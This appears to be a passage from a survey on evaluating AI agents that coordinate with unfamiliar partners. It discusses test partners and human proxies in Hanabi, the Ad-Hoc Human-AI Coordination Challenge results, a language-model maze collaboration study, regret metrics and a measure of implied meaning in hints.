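The easiest partners to obtain are trained agents that the tested agent has not trained with. Strouse and colleagues used self-play agents that differed in random seed, network design and training time, and untrained agents to represent partners with little skill. They used the results, along with those from a human proxy, to decide which agents to test with people. Such tests can show that an agent copes with unfamiliar behaviour. But as Chirra and colleagues object, partners can be new and varied without resembling anyone the agent will work with.

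Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, recommend test partners that are strong but different from one another. A strong partner can score highly with at least one other agent. The researchers measure the diversity of a group as

D = 1 − (average cross-play score / maximum score).

For the four trained agents in the corridor, D is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. But D doesn't distinguish between reasons for failure. Agents that get stuck whenever a plate is in an unusual place would also have a high D, even if they all followed the same convention.

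With hand-written partners, the tester knows which conventions each one can follow. The tester can therefore work out the best achievable score and see why an agent fell short of it, as in the tests of ConventionPlay. However, hand-written partners adapt only in ways their programmer thought of. Sriraman and colleagues also tested ConventionPlay with trained adaptive partners that were made to stop adapting after a set number of steps. The longer the partners could adapt, the greater ConventionPlay's advantage over other agents.

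Human proxies follow conventions that people use, and a tester can run thousands of games with them. But an agent trained with a similar model can score better with a proxy than it would with real people. Carroll and colleagues thought the imitation model they used in training was probably closer to their proxy than to a real person.

Only tests with live people can show how well an agent works with people and whether they like the agent. These tests are expensive, so samples are often small. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), for instance, tested agents with a human proxy and then with 20 people. It is also hard to know how well an agent could have done with a particular person, because nobody knows which other conventions that person would have accepted.

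### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Researchers had tested Hanabi agents with human proxies before, but had kept the proxies and their training data private, so others couldn't repeat the tests. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, set up a common test with four proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They built them in two stages:

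1. A recurrent network learned to predict people's moves from 101,096 two-player games or 46,525 three-player games. The records came from hanab.live, a website whose players use the H-group conventions.
2. The network then practised in self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from the human style.

In the second stage, the network minimises

L = (1 − λ) L_SP + λ D_KL.

L_SP is the self-play loss, D_KL measures how much the network's move probabilities differ from those it learned by imitation, and λ sets the balance between the two.

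The second stage was necessary because networks trained only by imitation often made three mistakes, which gives a Hanabi team a score of 0. When they played with copies of themselves, this happened in 11% and 18% of two-player games and in 76% and 66% of three-player games. After the second stage, it happened in at most 0.34% of games. The finished proxies averaged about 23 out of 25 points with two players and 21 with three.

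Dizdarević and colleagues checked in three ways whether the proxies still played like people. The proxies worked well with the imitation networks, apart from some games that failed completely. In new human games, the two-player proxies' first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, and their top four choices included it 95% of the time. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did, and had about as much information about the cards they played.

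These checks are reassuring about the proxies' general style, but they are weaker evidence about particular conventions, because two players can give the same number of hints and mean different things by them.

Entrants receive only 3,079 of the human games, so that they must use limited data well. The organisers keep the proxies on their own server. Each entrant registers in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the proxies. An optional second task is to predict people's moves in unseen games.

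The table gives the first results.

| Agent | Two players, mean | Two players, median | Three players, mean | Three players, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Trained with an imitation model | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Imitation, then self-play | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
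| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with H-group conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| Human proxies, for comparison | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

Off-belief learning used no human games and had the best two-player score. Dizdarević and colleagues also trained an agent with an imitation model based on the full two-player dataset. It scored 22.59, compared with 19.41 when the imitation model was based on less data, so the shortage of data had lowered the score. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played only 100 games, so its scores are less precise.

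Predicting people's moves well did not guarantee playing well with them. The agent that only imitated people predicted their moves better than the other two-player entrants but had the lowest score.

### Does a proxy adapt as a person would?

A person who gets an odd hint may read the next one differently. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that the proxies can do this too. The proxies' networks don't change during a test, but they take in everything that has happened in the game, so an unexpected move can affect how they respond to later ones.

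None of the three checks measured this, though it is plausible. The proxies learned from games between people who used H-group conventions, then practised with copies of themselves. They can have had little experience with a partner who meant something else by a hint. A person who plays ten games with an agent can also learn from one game to the next, while a proxy remembers only the current game. Dizdarević and colleagues describe the challenge as one-sided, with only the entrant's agent adapting.

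The challenge is therefore a good test of whether an agent suits H-group players, but a weaker test of whether an agent and a person could develop a convention together. To find out how much this matters, researchers could give people and proxies the same partner with unusual hints and compare how quickly each stops misreading the hints. Dizdarević and colleagues agree that the final check on the proxies must involve live people.

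### Language models in a shared maze

*The Collaboration Gap* tests whether language models can settle on a way of describing things as they talk. Two models have to find a path through a six-by-six maze. Each gets a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The models must agree on every move, but nobody tells them how to refer to the cells. Another model then reads the conversation and extracts the agreed route.

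The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the number of steps in the shortest path from start to goal and b is the number of steps between the pair and the goal when they stop. A pair that stops two steps from the goal on an eight-step path scores 0.75.

The researchers first tested 32 models alone with a complete map, and about half solved nearly every maze. Each model then worked alone with the two partial maps, and about a third did significantly worse. Finally, each model worked with a copy of itself, with one partial map each, and nearly all did worse than they had alone. Testing each model alone with both partial maps let the researchers separate the difficulty of combining the maps from the difficulty of working with a partner.

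In one failure, two copies of Grok 3 used coordinates, but one gave the row first and the other read the column first. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the models had no early sign of the mismatch.

Which model spoke first also affected the results. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 started and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. In one example, o3 opened by proposing a coordinate system, stating where the start was and asking for the missing cells. When it went second, it partly copied the weaker model's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 considerably improved a conversation between two weaker models, even though o3 had seen only half the map. Bringing o3 in later helped less.

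These models are old by late 2026, and no people took part. But people usually write the first message to an AI agent, so an agent that copies an unclear opening could have the same trouble with a human partner. Testers should try both orders and report the results separately. The average for o3 and GPT-4.1 mini across both orders is about 0.70, even though one order worked much better than the other.

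### What an average return hides

In two-player games with the H-group conventions, DeepSeek-R1's mean score was 9.91, but its median was 0. At least half its games failed completely, so the rest must have averaged about 20 or more. A reader who saw only the mean might think DeepSeek-R1 was a consistently mediocre partner.

Two agents can also have the same average score but different results with individual partners. At the 75% threshold in a single round of Cat and Dog, removing the wall and signalling both average 5. An agent that removes the wall earns 5 with every partner, while one that signals earns 10 with most partners and −10 with the rest.

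*ZSC-Eval* (2023) adds that an average return doesn't show how high the score could have been, and that some partners can achieve much more than others. Suppose the best possible score is 100 with one partner and 20 with another. One agent scores 90 and 5, and a second scores 72 and 20. The first has the higher average score (47.5 against 46), but the second averages a larger share of the best possible score (86% against 57.5%). *ZSC-Eval* therefore proposes comparing each score with that of an approximate best response to the same partner, and reporting the spread as well as the average.

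The difference between those two scores is the agent's regret, which Nekoei and colleagues add up over repeated games to measure how quickly an agent adapts:

adaptation regret = T × C* − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T),

where T is the number of games, C* is the best score to compare with and C₁, C₂ and so on are the agent's actual scores.

An agent's regret depends on the choice of C*, the score it is compared against. If the best anyone can do with a partner is 15, an agent that scores 15 has no regret when C* is 15, but a regret of 10 a game when C* is 25, the maximum Hanabi score. Nekoei and colleagues used 25 and found that changing it did not alter their overall findings.

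Adaptation regret can hide progress too. With C* = 20, an agent that scores 10, 15 and then 20 has a total regret of 15, the same as an agent that scores 15 all three times, even though only the first has learned to play with its partner. For this reason, Nekoei and colleagues also report scores at several points during adaptation. Their Hanabi agents typically needed millions of games to adapt to partners trained by other methods, far more than any person would play.

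### Measuring each response

An evaluation should show whether an agent probed too much, played safe too often or relied on a convention its partner didn't share. For example, the ten-round version of Cat and Dog could pair the tested agent, as Alice, with three hand-written Bobs. The first uses the code that Alice tries first, the second uses the opposite code, and the third bails whenever he sees only the light but names the animal correctly if Alice removes the wall. Alice could score at most 100 with each of the first two and 50 with the third.

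The table compares three versions of Alice. One always removes the wall. Another tries a code, switches codes after a wrong guess, and removes the wall from then on if Bob bails. The third always signals with the same code.

| Measure | Always reveals | Tests and adjusts | Never changes code | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 50 | 75.2 | 1.7 | In use |
| Average regret against the best policy for each Bob | 33.3 | 8.2 | 81.7 | In use |
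| Average reward lost while probing | 0 | 8.2 | no probes | Proposal |
| Rounds to agreement with the two Bobs who use a code | never | 1 and 2 | 1 and never | In use |
| Needless fallbacks, as a share of rounds with those two Bobs | 100% | 0% | 0% | Proposal |
| False assumptions, as a share of signals | no signals | 0% | 60% | Proposal |

Sriraman and colleagues already measure how many steps an agent takes to match a fixed partner, and compare its reward with the best reward that partner could achieve. Counting the reward lost during those steps would be a small addition, and would distinguish between probes that take the same number of steps but lose different amounts of reward.

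The number of needless fallbacks measures under-coordination. Hayler and colleagues report how often language models remove the wall, but that rate alone doesn't show under-coordination, because removing the wall is often the right choice. The count in the table relies on hindsight. An agent that has learned nothing about Bob's code, and thinks the two codes equally likely, gains nothing on average by testing one in the last two rounds. It would be fairer to leave out those rounds and count only the other eight as needless.

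The number of false assumptions measures over-coordination. The table counts a signal as a false assumption only if Bob has already misread or ignored the same code, because a first attempt can be a sensible test even if it fails. A one-round game provides no earlier evidence, so the tester would instead have to check whether the agent signalled when the chance of being understood was below the 75% threshold.

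These counts are easy to make with hand-written partners because the tester knows what each one could have done. With people, the tester would have to estimate this, perhaps by asking them afterwards how they read each signal.

### Measuring meaning beyond the literal hint

In Hanabi, researchers can detect some use of implied meaning from game records alone. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculate how likely each played card was to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player could see. The gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. In one of their examples, a card has eight equally likely possibilities, three of them playable, so the literal chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If people fail only 10% of the time when they play such cards, the gap is 52.5 percentage points.

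A play's literal chance of failure is calculated from only the literal content of the partner's choices. If those choices convey nothing more, the gap between this chance and the actual failure rate provably tends to zero over many games, given a fair shuffle and no outside information. In games between people, the literal chance of failure averaged 31.4%, but only 5.3% of plays failed, a gap of 26.2 points. The gap was 16.4 points for people playing with AI partners. It was −0.6 points for pairs of rule-based AI agents, mostly because they played cards that were certain to be safe.

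The gap also depended on which AI people played with. People's plays failed 34.4% of the time with an agent called Outer, which doesn't reason about intentions when it gives hints, and 14.4% of the time with one called Full, which does. The cards people chose were about equally risky on a literal reading with both agents.

When people played a card that no hint had pointed to, 22.3% of the plays failed with human partners and 84.3% failed with AI partners. Based on the literal meaning of the hints, the expected failure rates were 68.5% with human partners and 72.2% with AI partners. People may have been relying on conventions that the AI didn't share, but the gap can't establish why they chose those cards. The two groups of people were also different, and two participants made more than half of the human plays in the games with AI.

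A larger gap doesn't mean better play. An agent that plays only cards it knows are safe has a gap of zero, however informative its partner's hints are. Fukushima and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap alongside the score.

### Asking the partner

Researchers often ask people how hard they found it to work with an agent, because game records can't show this. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, people rated their workload, trust in the agent and satisfaction, as well as how smoothly the team worked and how well it coordinated.

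Ratings like these are widely used, but they don't show who adapted to whom. Asking people this directly and comparing their answers with the record of play would help. The same study also changed an agent's partner halfway through a game to test whether the agent notices that its partner's behaviour has changed. If the partners were people, the newcomer could rate an agent that had already grown used to someone else.
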